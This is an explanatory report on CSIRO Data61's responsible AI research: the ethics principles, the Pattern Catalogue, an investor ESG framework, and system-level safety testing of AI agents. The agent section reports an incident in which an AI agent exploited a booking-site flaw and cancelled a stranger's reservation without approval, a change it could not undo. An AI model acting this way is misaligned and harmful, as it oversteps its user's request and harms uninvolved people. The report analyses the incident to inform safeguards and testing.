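# Australia's National AI Centre and CSIRO Data61's responsible AI research

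## From ethics principles to the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, 2019 to 2023

The National AI Centre is the Australian Government body that helps organisations adopt AI. It began in 2021 inside Data61, the data and digital research unit of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Centre moved from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024, and CSIRO merged Data61 into a larger unit in 2026.

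Data61 also had researchers working on responsible AI, which means developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while limiting the risk of harm. The Centre wrote guidance for businesses, and the researchers wrote papers, design methods and a book. Both groups were at Data61, but that doesn't prove the guidance came out of the research.

Data61's interest in the subject is older than the Centre. In 2019, after research by Data61, the Australian Government adopted eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles:

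1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: the system does good for individuals, society and the environment.
2. Human-centred values: it respects human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
3. Fairness: it is inclusive and accessible, and does not unfairly discriminate.
4. Privacy protection and security: it upholds privacy rights and keeps data secure.
5. Reliability and safety: it works as intended for as long as it is in use.
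6. Transparency and explainability: people can find out when an AI system is dealing with them or significantly affecting them, and what it is doing and why.
7. Contestability: people whom it significantly affects can challenge its use or its output in good time.
8. Accountability: identifiable people answer for each phase of the system's life, and humans can oversee it.

Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu led the work that tried to turn this list into engineering practices. According to his CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*, Zhu ran Data61's software research programme from 2015 to 2025 and then headed Data61 until 2026. Lu, also at Data61, is first author of both the interview study and the pattern catalogue described below. They approached ethics as software engineers, and Zhu titled a 2023 conference keynote "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI".

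### The gap they wanted to fill

By the early 2020s, governments, companies and other organisations had issued nearly 100 sets of AI ethics principles. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) complained that without further guidance these principles left practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". For example, developers building a bank's loan approval model can agree that AI should respect human autonomy and still not know what to build.

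Technical research gave developers things to build for only some of the ethics principles. Fairness can be measured, for example as the difference in approval rates between two groups, and an algorithm can then reduce that difference. Privacy also lends itself to mathematics, but autonomy doesn't. Lu and colleagues' table of responsible AI tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon shows this imbalance. Of the 40 tools, two address contestability, one addresses accountability, and none addresses human-centred values or wellbeing.

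Most of those tools also deal only with the model, which is one component of a larger system. The bank's loan model takes data from other systems, and a loan officer or other software acts on its output. The model could pass every fairness test while the bank still gave refused applicants no way to appeal. Some guidebooks, checklists and documentation templates did address the gap between principles and algorithms, but Lu and colleagues thought these were ad hoc and only offered more detailed prompts, so practitioners still had to invent their own solutions.

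### Asking CSIRO's own developers

Before proposing solutions, the group asked people who build AI how they handled ethics. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. They presented the study at a software engineering conference in 2022. All 21 interviewees worked at CSIRO, according to the companion paper, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022). Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led a team or a group. The median interview lasted 37 minutes. The researchers gave each interviewee a summary of the eight principles beforehand and later sorted the transcripts by principle.

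Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, accountability in 13, wellbeing in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3. The interviews lasted half an hour and participants already had the list of principles, so these counts are weak evidence of what anyone did at work. However, human-centred values, the principle mentioned least, was also one of the two for which the big companies offered no tools.

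Of the study's thirteen findings, the one about risk assessment had the most influence on later work. Lu and colleagues described current practice as "done-once-and-forget". One interviewee's project, for example, had gone through a lengthy privacy assessment, but a single assessment at one step of development cannot cover a system that keeps learning from new data. Interviewees wanted to keep checking systems after deployment, but found established methods for running machine-learning systems of little help.

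The interviews also showed that projects often left out ethical requirements or stated them as aims that nobody could check. One interviewee, who worked on forecasting the yield of a grass species, felt good about the environmental benefit, but projects treated this kind of benefit as an objective, not as something to verify. When principles conflicted, as privacy and reliability can, developers usually followed one and overrode the other without asking the people affected to decide. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), another companion paper, discusses these conflicts at more length. Much of the work was also manual, and one team had looked through a large set of images to make sure none contained a person.

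Some projects had good practices. One interviewee had sometimes chosen a model that was easier to explain over one that performed slightly better. In a clinical project, doctors could send a patient to the next review even if the model had not flagged that patient as high risk.

The sample is the obvious weakness. The interviewees all worked for one organisation and had either volunteered or been recommended by colleagues. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the opinions might not represent the wider community, but believed the study would generalise to most teams that develop AI. That seems too optimistic, because most of the interviewees were researchers who concentrated on building models, and a team at a bank with a launch date and a million customers works under different pressures. The findings are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

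Lu and colleagues ended the study by proposing to write up solutions as patterns, and they offered a template and a first batch. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem, documented with its context, benefits, drawbacks and known uses. Douglas, a co-author who carried out some of the interviews, confirms that the interviewees' answers informed the design patterns.

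### How the catalogue came together

The group had used interviews earlier, but for the full catalogue it carried out a multivocal literature review. This kind of review covers academic papers and "grey" literature, which companies, governments and other organisations publish outside journals. Grey literature matters because many industry practices never appear in academic papers.

The search combined three terms, "AI", "responsible" and "solution", each with synonyms. The researchers took the synonyms for "responsible" from Australia's eight principles, so the 2019 list partly determined what the 2022 search could find. They searched ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, Springer Link and Google Scholar for academic work, and Google for grey literature, reading only the first ten pages of Google results. The cut-off was 31 July 2022.

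The researchers kept a source if it presented a governance, process or design solution, or a tool, for responsible AI. They excluded sources that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, because the review was meant to address the gap between the two. For the academic literature, they then took the top-cited paper from each of the five databases on responsible AI in general and on each principle, where one existed, and followed citations outward from these papers. This left 205 academic items and 69 grey literature items. The grey literature count understates the material, because the researchers counted Microsoft as one item although its website offered 13 tools.

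The researchers used their judgement to turn sources into patterns. For instance, several papers used federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. The researchers generalised these examples into a pattern named "federated learner". They sorted the resulting patterns into three groups.

| Group | Patterns described | How the group divides | Examples |
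|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level governance | 24 | Eight each for industry, organisation and team | Regulatory sandbox, ethics committee, diverse team |
| Trustworthy process | 17 | Requirements 4, design 5, implementation 3, testing 2, operation 3 | AI suitability assessment, ethical user story |
| Product design | 14 | Supply chain 4, system 3, operation infrastructure 7 | Federated learner, AI mode switcher, ethical black box |

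That makes 55 patterns, but the total varies between papers. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 63, including 22 product patterns, although its own table lists 21. The catalogue paper leaves out seven of the product patterns in that table, including a fairness assessor and a generator of random noise for protecting privacy. Both are close to the algorithm-level techniques that the review set aside.

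Every pattern follows the same template. The template starts with a summary, the pattern's type and its objective, then lists the target users, affected stakeholders, and relevant development stages and ethics principles. It then covers the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. The objective is "trustworthiness", "trust" or both. Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to meet the principles, and trust is people's estimate of that ability, which may be too high or too low.

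CSIRO put the patterns online, and its public introduction compares them to a deck of instructional cards. In December 2023, Addison-Wesley released *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, in which Lu, Whittle, Zhu and Xiwei Xu wrote up the material for practitioners. The book includes an appendix on the patterns and a chapter on diversity and inclusion. Lu, Zhu and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *ACM Computing Surveys* in April 2024.

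### Three patterns and one loan model

The bank's loan model is a fair test of what the patterns offer, and the researchers also use lending as an example. In the online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, a loan officer is a typical "AI user" and a loan applicant is a typical "AI impacted subject".

CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* (RAI stands for responsible AI) describes a governance pattern for management teams that applies at every stage and covers all eight principles. The organisation designs a framework for measuring how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, or extends its existing IT risk framework. It works with its risk committee, developers and prospective purchasers, uses checklists or questions to guide the process, and includes concrete metrics so that the score doesn't rest on opinion. The benefits are oversight, early identification of risks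 and controls to match them. CSIRO lists three drawbacks: ratings can stay subjective, especially for principles that are hard to quantify; organisations tend to assess once and stop; and assessment can take up attention and money that should go to reducing the risk. A related pattern, for dynamic risk assessment, is meant to address the problem of one-off assessments.

At the bank, the committee might worry that a model trained on past decisions will learn to reject applicants from suburbs the bank used to avoid. The committee rates the risk and assigns it a metric, such as the gap in approval rates between applicants from different suburbs with similar incomes and debts. It repeats this whenever the bank retrains the model or lending conditions change.

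CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* describes a process pattern for testers and the people who will use the system. They turn each ethical requirement into a test with a clear pass mark, and the tests then serve as a contract between the customer and the development team. The team records who fixed which problem and how, and may appoint a leader for each principle. The tests let the team measure how far the system meets its requirements, and they can raise users' confidence. But they need frequent updating as requirements change, and they may not cover every ethical concern. The test data can also have problems, so a related pattern calls for an ethical check of the test cases.

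For the loan model, the concern about suburbs becomes a requirement that two applications with the same income, debts and repayment history get the same decision wherever the applicants live. Testers generate thousands of such pairs and count how often the decisions differ. The drawback about coverage applies here, because a test that varies only the suburb will miss a model that has learned to use another detail as a stand-in for the suburb.

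Architects and developers build the product pattern, CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, into the system itself. It lets a user or operator turn the AI component on and off while the system is running. Staff can review the component's decisions before they take effect or undo them afterwards. A built-in guard keeps the component inside set conditions, and a complaints channel lets users and operators report bad decisions. CSIRO expects the pattern to increase trust, autonomy and room to contest decisions. It warns that performance then depends heavily on the non-AI parts of the system, and that frequent switching may cause trouble in real-time systems.

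So the bank might let the model decide small loans alone, limit it to recommendations on large ones, and block it from any type of loan missing from its training data. A loan officer could overrule the model, and the operators could shut it off if the suburb gap reappeared. The real-time warning matters less here than it would in a car, because a loan decision can usually wait an hour. The other warning matters a great deal, because shutting off the model leaves applicants with whatever quality of service the bank's staff and older software can provide.

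The patterns fit together and give a team much more guidance than "be fair" does. But none of the three specifies how many flipped pairs are too many, or how large a gap should trigger the switch. The bank has to choose those thresholds itself, and much of the ethical judgement lies in that choice.

### Do the patterns reduce harm?

Each pattern's list of known uses is the closest thing it has to evidence. The risk assessment pattern lists other frameworks, from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the governments of Canada and New South Wales, plus CSIRO's own question bank. The acceptance testing pattern lists three research papers, two of them on detecting discrimination by machine-learning models. The mode switcher pattern lists vehicles from Tesla, Waymo and Baidu.

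A known use shows that someone has applied a pattern, but not that the pattern helps. Baidu's autonomous minibus switches to manual driving when the staff member on board brakes, but finding out whether this prevents injuries would require crash figures with and without the feature. Relying on known uses is easier to defend in ordinary software, where a bad design tends to cause problems for its own developers before long, whereas a bank can run an unfair loan model for years without causing its staff any trouble.

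The review could not have closed this gap, given how it chose its sources. Sources qualified by presenting a solution, and none of the listed criteria concerned whether the solution had worked. Lu and colleagues discussed threats to validity in searching and screening: the field's loose vocabulary, the risk of missing relevant studies, and selection bias, since one researcher did the screening and another checked a random sample. They did not claim to have shown that the patterns work, but wrote that they planned to validate the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects.

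Lu and colleagues had come closest to a trial in the chatbot article, which they wrote with co-authors at the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. They divided the building of a financial-services chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and matched risks at each stage to patterns. At the planning stage, for instance, they turned an Indigenous customer's wish for answers in English and an Indigenous language into a user story, and then into a requirement that every response offer both. One benefit of the exercise was that it identified two patterns missing from the catalogue. It also showed that people who know the catalogue well can find an entry for most risks. Lu and colleagues concluded that it demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness, but they did not measure whether the chatbot gave fewer harmful answers or compare it with one built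 without the patterns.

*Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, presents the catalogue as a prominent example of a framework for putting responsible AI into practice, and *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) cites it. CSIRO has mapped the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which may help companies with compliance, and its researchers later wrote a separate catalogue for AI agents. The citations show that the catalogue has reached other researchers, but neither they nor the mapping test whether the patterns are effective.

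The whole field has the same shortage of evidence. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) notes that responsible AI lacks empirically proven methods and that practitioners often can't tell when a tool is appropriate. The catalogue does better than most at helping them judge this, since each entry states its context, users and drawbacks. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) still describes a wide gap between principles and practice, even though more than 80 ethics frameworks have appeared since 2016.

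A lack of solutions may never have been the main obstacle. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on practitioners in industry. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more routine, but that practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well. A developer at the bank can look up acceptance testing in a few minutes, but needs the bank's managers to grant a month to write the tests and the authority to hold back a release that fails them. The catalogue has an entry on "leadership commitment", but it can help only if the managers are willing to read it.

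## The investor framework with Alphinity, 2023 to 2024

Shareholders can put pressure on a company's managers in ways that its developers can't. In 2023, Data61 and Alphinity Investment Management, a Sydney firm that manages Australian and global share funds, started working on a method for shareholders to judge how responsibly a company uses AI.

Alphinity already assessed companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, which investors use to judge a company beyond its accounts. However, according to Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), ESG frameworks had no measures of responsible AI itself, although they covered related issues such as data privacy and cyber security. Data61 had written many questions about AI, but they were for people who build or manage the systems, and a shareholder can't inspect a system such as a bank's loan model.

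CSIRO and Alphinity announced the partnership in June 2023. Jessica Cairns, Alphinity's head of ESG, expected that investors would increasingly need to identify AI risks to a company's governance, operations and reputation. Zhu hoped the work would help Australian businesses attract overseas investment.

The project had begun that February. The two teams interviewed companies, used the interviews to design the framework, published research and expert advice, and then built spreadsheet templates for investors. By 29 April 2024, when Keck (2024) introduced the framework on CSIRO's website, anyone could download the report for free.

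Cairns worked on the framework with an ESG analyst, Moana Nottage, and a portfolio manager, Mary Manning. Data61's team was Lu, Sunny Lee, Harsha Perera and Sarah Kaur. The questions and metrics came largely from their unit's earlier research. The project team also included Judy Slatyer, who led a responsible AI think tank at the National AI Centre.

### Few companies published their AI policies

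The teams interviewed 28 listed companies from eight sectors. About 60% were Australian, and a quarter were financial companies. They also studied the public documents of 25 more companies, 19 of them global.

Of the companies interviewed, 62% had an AI strategy or were starting one, and 40% had an internal responsible AI policy. Only 10%, or about three companies, had published their policy. All 25 companies in the desk research had announced a recent AI initiative, but only 52% presented AI as a key opportunity in recent annual reports. Alphinity and CSIRO also cited a 2023 World Benchmarking Alliance finding that 19 of 200 companies had announced AI principles.

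An interim brochure, CSIRO and Alphinity's *Assessing Responsible AI through an ESG lens* (2023), reported that 39% of interviewed companies had a *public* policy or framework, and counted 30 interviews. The final report doesn't explain why either figure changed. The brochure's sector percentages are consistent only with a total of 28 companies, and 11 out of 28 is 39%, almost the same as the final figure for internal policies. The brochure probably labelled internal policies as public ones, so 10% is the safer figure for public policies.

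These 2024 findings come from interviews held mostly in 2023, so they are of little use for judging current disclosure. Alphinity's *One Year On* (2025) has no updated percentage. By then, Alphinity had noticed more companies committing to policies, but it still described Commonwealth Bank as one of the only Australian companies with a public position on responsible AI. It thought companies were at an early stage of reporting figures such as the number of AI incidents, audits and complaints.

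In the interviews, companies consistently raised data privacy and cyber security, but none identified human rights or modern slavery as a concern. CSIRO's own developers had rarely mentioned human-centred values either. Many companies had not considered managing AI risks in the products they buy, even though a company that builds no AI can still get a biased hiring tool from a supplier.

### The framework, applied to an imaginary bank

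The framework has three parts, which investors can use separately or in order. The example here is an invented listed bank that uses AI to decide loans, answer customers' questions and filter spam. All its ratings are also invented.

The first part is a screen for material risk, meaning risk large enough to matter to an investor. It covers 27 use cases across nine sectors, and the template already contains an assessment of each one. Three factors determine whether a use case is high, medium or low risk:

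- **Regulatory risk** follows the categories of the European Union's AI Act, from unacceptable to low, plus a category for uses that nobody has yet classified.
- **Environmental and social impact** covers harms and benefits across nine topics, such as emissions, human rights, and diversity and inclusion.
- **Scope** distinguishes effects on one industry from effects on the wider economy or society.

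Credit scoring is one of the report's examples of high regulatory risk. Loan decisions also affect who can buy a home, so the investor rates the loan model as high risk and focuses on it. The chatbot is medium risk because it deals directly with people, and the spam filter is low risk.

The second part has ten yes-or-no governance indicators, each worth one point. A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 strong.

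| Indicator | What the investor looks for | Imaginary bank |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | The board or a committee has explicit responsibility for responsible AI and gets a report at least yearly | Yes |
| Board capability | At least one director has strong technology experience | Yes |
| Public policy | The company publishes a policy that fits recognised standards | No |
| Sensitive use cases | High-risk uses need extra oversight and approval | Yes |
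| Target | The policy has a clear target, such as the share of staff trained | No |
| Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI | Yes |
| Employee awareness | Staff learn about AI and its ethical risks | Yes |
| System integration | The policy is part of risk management, product development and purchasing | No |
| AI incidents | The company tracks incidents and reports them internally | Yes |
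| Metrics | The company reports its results to outsiders | No |

The bank scores six, which is moderate. The investor can find some answers in the annual report but will probably need to call the bank's investor relations staff for the rest. Equal weighting makes the score easy to calculate but rather crude, because a director who once ran a software company earns the bank as many points as a working system for tracking AI incidents.

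The third part is a detailed assessment against the eight AI Ethics Principles. Each principle has a leading question, and there are 42 sub-questions and 43 suggested metrics in total. The investor scores each sub-question from 0 to 5 and rates each principle as unacceptable, weak, acceptable or strong. They can also pick out questions by principle, by ESG topic, or by whether the company buys or develops AI. The sample questions include:

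- **Fairness:** does the company guard against racial, gender or other bias in its data? Metrics include the diversity of the people in the dataset.
- **Reliability and safety:** do independent experts evaluate its models, particularly any foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which many applications are built)?
- **Transparency and explainability:** does it tell users that they are dealing with AI? The metric is the percentage of interactions in which it does.
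- **Contestability:** can people outside the company complain through several channels? Metrics include the number of complaints and the time taken to resolve them.

Suppose the bank's head of AI says that staff check the training data for bias and test the model on pairs of applications that differ only by suburb. The investor gives that sub-question a 4. But refused applicants can only ring the general helpline, and the bank doesn't count complaints about loan decisions, so contestability is weak. The investor therefore asks the bank to publish its policy, create an appeals process and report how many appeals succeed, but gets no guidance from the framework on whether to sell the shares.

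Alphinity and CSIRO published their own worked example, an Australian consumer company that uses AI in its supply chain and wants to use it for marketing and customer service. The company scored five out of ten, and the investor had four requests, including a public policy and a social impact assessment. The example departs from the report's rules in two small ways. It rates one principle "moderate", which is not one of the four ratings, and its screen adds a fourth factor, future uptake. Two analysts who follow the report carefully could therefore rate the same company differently.

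### Where the questions came from

The 42 sub-questions came from Data61's Responsible AI Question Bank, a structured set of risk questions for organisations that build or use AI. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. The researchers took 382 questions from the frameworks of the European Union, Canada, New South Wales, Microsoft and NIST, condensed them to 293, and sorted them under the eight AI Ethics Principles.

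The questions have three levels. On transparency, an executive might answer whether all users can understand the system's results, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest model that would work. If the risk is low, an organisation can stop at the first level. If it is higher, the organisation can continue to the more detailed questions.

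The question bank had the same gaps as its sources. Lee and colleagues included 71 questions on wellbeing but only four on contestability, because only two of the five frameworks covered contestability. The big companies' tools had a similar gap.

In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) presented a later version of the bank, with 245 questions, and explained how they had drawn the investor questions from it. They also changed the bank as a result of the investor project. Altiorem, an online library on sustainable finance, traces 53% of the framework's assessment questions to the EU AI Act and 41% to NIST in its summary, *Integrating ESG and AI*. The summary also mentions a separate set of questions for foundation models, 13 mandatory and 8 optional.

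The framework's connection to Data61's research is well documented, but different people now answer the questions. In the original question bank, the question about having a way to audit the system is addressed to "you", and someone on the project can check. The investor version replaces "you" with "the company", and the answer may come from an investor relations officer who has never seen the system. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that even the original bank could become a box-ticking exercise. That risk seems greater when the person answering is further from the AI.

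### Does a high score mean anything?

The study was small, and its sample probably made companies look better than they were. Alphinity had invited companies that were relatively advanced in AI or actively exploring it. Even so, 34% declined (about 14 of 42, if all the others took part), some because they lacked AI maturity and others because they worried about market sensitivity. Companies with little AI progress to report had good reason to refuse, so the true share with a public policy may well have been below 10%. Altiorem lists the sample's representativeness among the study's limitations, along with a recommendation for broader testing.

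The sample matters more for one of the report's main conclusions, that a strong ESG record is a sign of responsible AI, than for the questions, most of which came from regulators and standards bodies. Alphinity and CSIRO based this conclusion on their impressions of the companies they interviewed and had no separate measure of how those companies' AI systems affected people. It's a reasonable guess, but a company with excellent climate reporting could still buy a poor hiring tool.

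Reliance on disclosure is a more serious problem. Investors mostly see what a company publishes or chooses to tell them, and the researchers repeatedly found companies that had a responsible AI framework but little evidence of implementing it. They suggested that investors should talk to companies at first, and that disclosure would improve as more investors asked. Zhu argued similarly in CSIRO's release statement that investors need to know where else to look until companies routinely publish policies and figures. Asking helps, because a vague answer is informative. But the investor still can't check a confident answer, and the imaginary bank could score ten out of ten while its model rejected good applicants because of their suburb.

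Alphinity also has a commercial interest, because a fund manager can win clients by being known for responsible investment and needs good relations with the companies it interviews. Two of its staff, Cairns and Nottage, co-wrote the academic account, *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024). All the case studies in the 2024 report present companies as leading the way. Alphinity's role is at least disclosed, and outsiders can read the indicators and sample questions, although CSIRO asks people to fill in a form to get the templates.

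Alphinity and CSIRO did not test the scores against later outcomes, which is the biggest gap. They could have scored companies in 2024 and then compared high and low scorers on AI incidents, fines, complaints and share returns. Altiorem reports that testing with investors confirmed the framework was usable and relevant, and Lee and colleagues planned a survey of users. Neither would show whether a company with eight points is less likely to harm its customers than one with three. At the release, Cairns described "early-stage success" in Alphinity's own investing, but gave no figures.

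### Use by investors since the release

Most of the evidence that the framework is used comes from Alphinity. Between May 2024 and May 2025 it held 15 further company meetings guided by the framework. It also carried out a responsible AI assessment of Aristocrat Leisure, a gambling machine and games company. It found that Aristocrat regularly reviewed its uses of AI and updated its board at least twice a year, and suggested a responsible AI policy as the next step. It made similar suggestions to the Spanish bank CaixaBank, the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical and others.

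Companies also used the framework. Alphinity reports that the health insurer Medibank adopted it to benchmark its practices, and that the Latin American e-commerce company MercadoLibre found it helpful for guiding its internal practices. Alphinity's *Responsible Investment Report 2025* (2026) includes responsible AI in its assessment of material ESG issues for 2025.

Altiorem's *AI and ESG*, a guide for ESG practitioners, draws on the framework, and the academic survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes it. But neither is evidence that another fund manager has used the framework to make an investment decision.

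In 2023, before the framework was finished, Alphinity suggested that Commonwealth Bank consider publishing its responsible AI policy, and the bank did so later that year. This is the clearest case of a company doing what Alphinity asked. The suggestion may have helped, but the bank had run ethical AI programmes since 2018 and might have published the policy anyway.

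## Safety engineering for generative AI and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Zhu and Lu think engineers should test the whole AI system: the model, the software and tools around it, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. As the loan example showed, a product can be unsafe even if its model is safe. Harm can also come from combining parts that each work as designed.

Zhu (2023) gave a keynote to software engineers in Melbourne called *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI*. The title strongly suggests that he thinks their profession should lead. A year later, he gave a seminar on testing, transparency and accountability. According to UTS's *Responsible AI Engineering*, it covered ways to put principles into practice "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models".

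*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The car's model may recognise every object around it, but the car must also steer precisely and avoid those objects.

### The agent that booked a gym class

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions to reach a goal it has been given. An Australian incident in August 2026 shows how much depends on things outside the model when an AI system can act.

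A man named Andrew asked his agent to book gym classes using OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the agent's report that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". The agent had tried this on the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

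The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, treated this as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD (2026) advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. It also advised software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities.

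The booking site didn't check who was cancelling, and the agent could cancel without asking Andrew but couldn't restore the lost place. The model also treated a stranger's place on the list as something it could experiment with. Fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the harm or made it easy to reverse.

### Where the safeguards go

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems*, set out where such fixes could go. A reference architecture is a template that a team adapts to its own system. This one has three layers:

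| Layer | What it contains | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its agents and the parts that deal with users and data | Refusing harmful requests; showing users the intermediate steps |
| Operation | The parts that monitor and manage the running system | A human or AI verifier; continuous risk assessment; a log |
| Supply chain | The parts involved in building or buying components | A register of where each component came from; matched records of model and data versions |

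The operation layer also includes runtime guardrails, software checks that can act before a request reaches the model, while the model is processing it, or before the output reaches the user.

In the gym case, a verifier could have stopped the cancellation and referred it to Andrew. The log would have recorded the request, the cancellation and the site's reply, with the time of each. The supply chain register might not have helped, because a record of who made the booking software wouldn't reveal the missing check unless it included security test results.

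Lu and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of these safeguards as part of seven design decisions. Using a verifier is less efficient than sending the model's answer straight to the user, so they suggest periodic checks where efficiency matters more than accuracy. Showing the intermediate steps can build trust but may expose private data or trade secrets. Dividing a task among several agents can improve performance, but it requires the agents to communicate and makes the design more complex.

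Lu and colleagues evaluated the template only by fitting it to an existing system, a CSIRO chatbot that helps scientists assess the risks of their AI projects. The chatbot used GPT-4 and drew on a database of AI incidents, the Question Bank and the Pattern Catalogue. It rejected irrelevant questions, recorded conversations and let a human expert edit its answers. They concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable". One chatbot built by the same organisation is weak support for that conclusion, especially as the team was still building its component register. They did not measure whether the safeguards made the answers safer. According to CSIRO, the magazine *IEEE Software* chose the paper as its best of the year.

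### What a model test would miss

Xia and Zhu begin their evaluation framework by defining terms, because AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists use words such as "testing" and "assessment" differently. In the framework, evaluation means assessing something against criteria, with or without running it, while testing means running it on chosen cases. Verification means checking whether it meets its specified requirements, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs.

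Model evaluation covers accuracy and qualities such as robustness, security and fairness. For a general-purpose model, it also covers capabilities, including dangerous ones that nobody planned. Testers compare the model with others on standard benchmarks, then attack it with difficult scenarios (red teaming). System evaluation applies similar tests to the finished product and adds usability, risks to people and longer-term effects on society. It also covers how tools, guardrails and users change what the model can do.

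A test of the gym agent's underlying model would use written requests. Testers might ask the model to pick out the class and time from a message, or to cancel a stranger's booking so that its user could have the place. A model that got all these details right and refused every cancellation could still do what Andrew's agent did, because Andrew only asked to move up a waitlist and the agent came up with the cancellation itself.

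In a system test, the tester would give the agent a working copy of the booking site, with four invented customers on the waitlist, and ask it to move the fourth one up. The tester would compare the list before and after, and fail the agent if another customer's place had changed without approval. One run isn't enough, because an agent can act differently on the same request. If it cancels a stranger's place in 2% of runs, the tester has a 64% chance of catching it at least once in 50 runs and a 98% chance in 200. The tester should also log in as the fourth customer and try to cancel the first customer's place by hand, which would take a minute and would have found the flaw.

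The test's reliability depends on how closely the copy matches the real site, though. If the permission checks work in the copy but not on the real site, the agent can't cancel anyone else's place during the test, so it passes.

Xia and Zhu's paper offers definitions, a taxonomy and a map of which organisations should evaluate what during development and use, but no experiment. They call the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but leave it outside the paper's scope. This is unfortunate, because the gym agent failed where the AI interacted with the booking software. The map is also hard to apply to this case. It covers those who produce, supply, deploy and use AI, their partners, and anyone affected. The company that wrote the booking software could have fixed the flaw, but it appears only as an affected party. Andrew was both deployer and user, but someone booking a gym class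 would not be expected to build a test site first.

Other researchers now run system tests of this kind. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six agents on 205 cases in 13 categories of attack to examine how risk spreads once a model can use tools, carry out long plans and keep information between steps.

### Testing after release

A gym can change its website the day after an agent passes its tests. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, therefore proposed a cycle that continues after release (an LLM is a large language model). It has four steps:

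1. Write an evaluation plan from the users' goals, the legal and ethical requirements, and the agent's design, giving priority to the most serious risks.
2. Develop test cases from benchmarks, expert knowledge and earlier failures, with artificial data for rare situations.
3. Test the agent before release and keep evaluating it in use, looking at its plans and tool calls as well as its final results.
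4. Use the results to adjust the running agent, redesign it or change the model, and then update the tests.

They based the cycle on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools and frameworks. The counts show how rarely researchers worked in this way:

| Finding | Academic sources (134) | Tools and frameworks (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only before deployment | 125 (93%) | 12 (44%) |
| Main focus on the model | 89 (66%) | 4 (15%) |
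| Fixed test cases only | 131 (98%) | 22 (81%) |
| Results used to improve the agent | 39 (29%) | 22 (81%) |
| Automated evaluators only | 118 (88%) | 12 (44%) |

The model-focus figures need some caution because Xia and colleagues report exactly the same counts for a separate question, whether studies relied on overall scores or examined intermediate steps. They may have treated the two questions as one, or copied the numbers by mistake. The main search also dates from June 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

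The group tried the cycle on a real project, an assistant that helps Australian tax professionals analyse complicated cases using documents from the tax office. The main risks were wrong advice and leaks of personal financial data. Tax professionals and tax office representatives helped prepare the test cases. The tests exposed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, and the team changed the workflow to fix them. It also tightened controls on sensitive or outdated tax information.

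This is the closest the agent work comes to a field trial, but Xia and colleagues report no scores from before or after the changes and no comparison with ordinary testing. They were involved mostly before release, and the pilot ran in a simulated environment. Their paper criticises researchers for stopping at deployment, but the new part of its own cycle, evaluation after deployment, remains untested.

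### Design patterns and records for agents

*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023) is a design template that adapted the group's architecture to agents. Liu, Lo and colleagues then described 18 patterns in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), in the spirit of the earlier Pattern Catalogue. They drew on a review of 57 studies and looked for known uses in industry material and real products.

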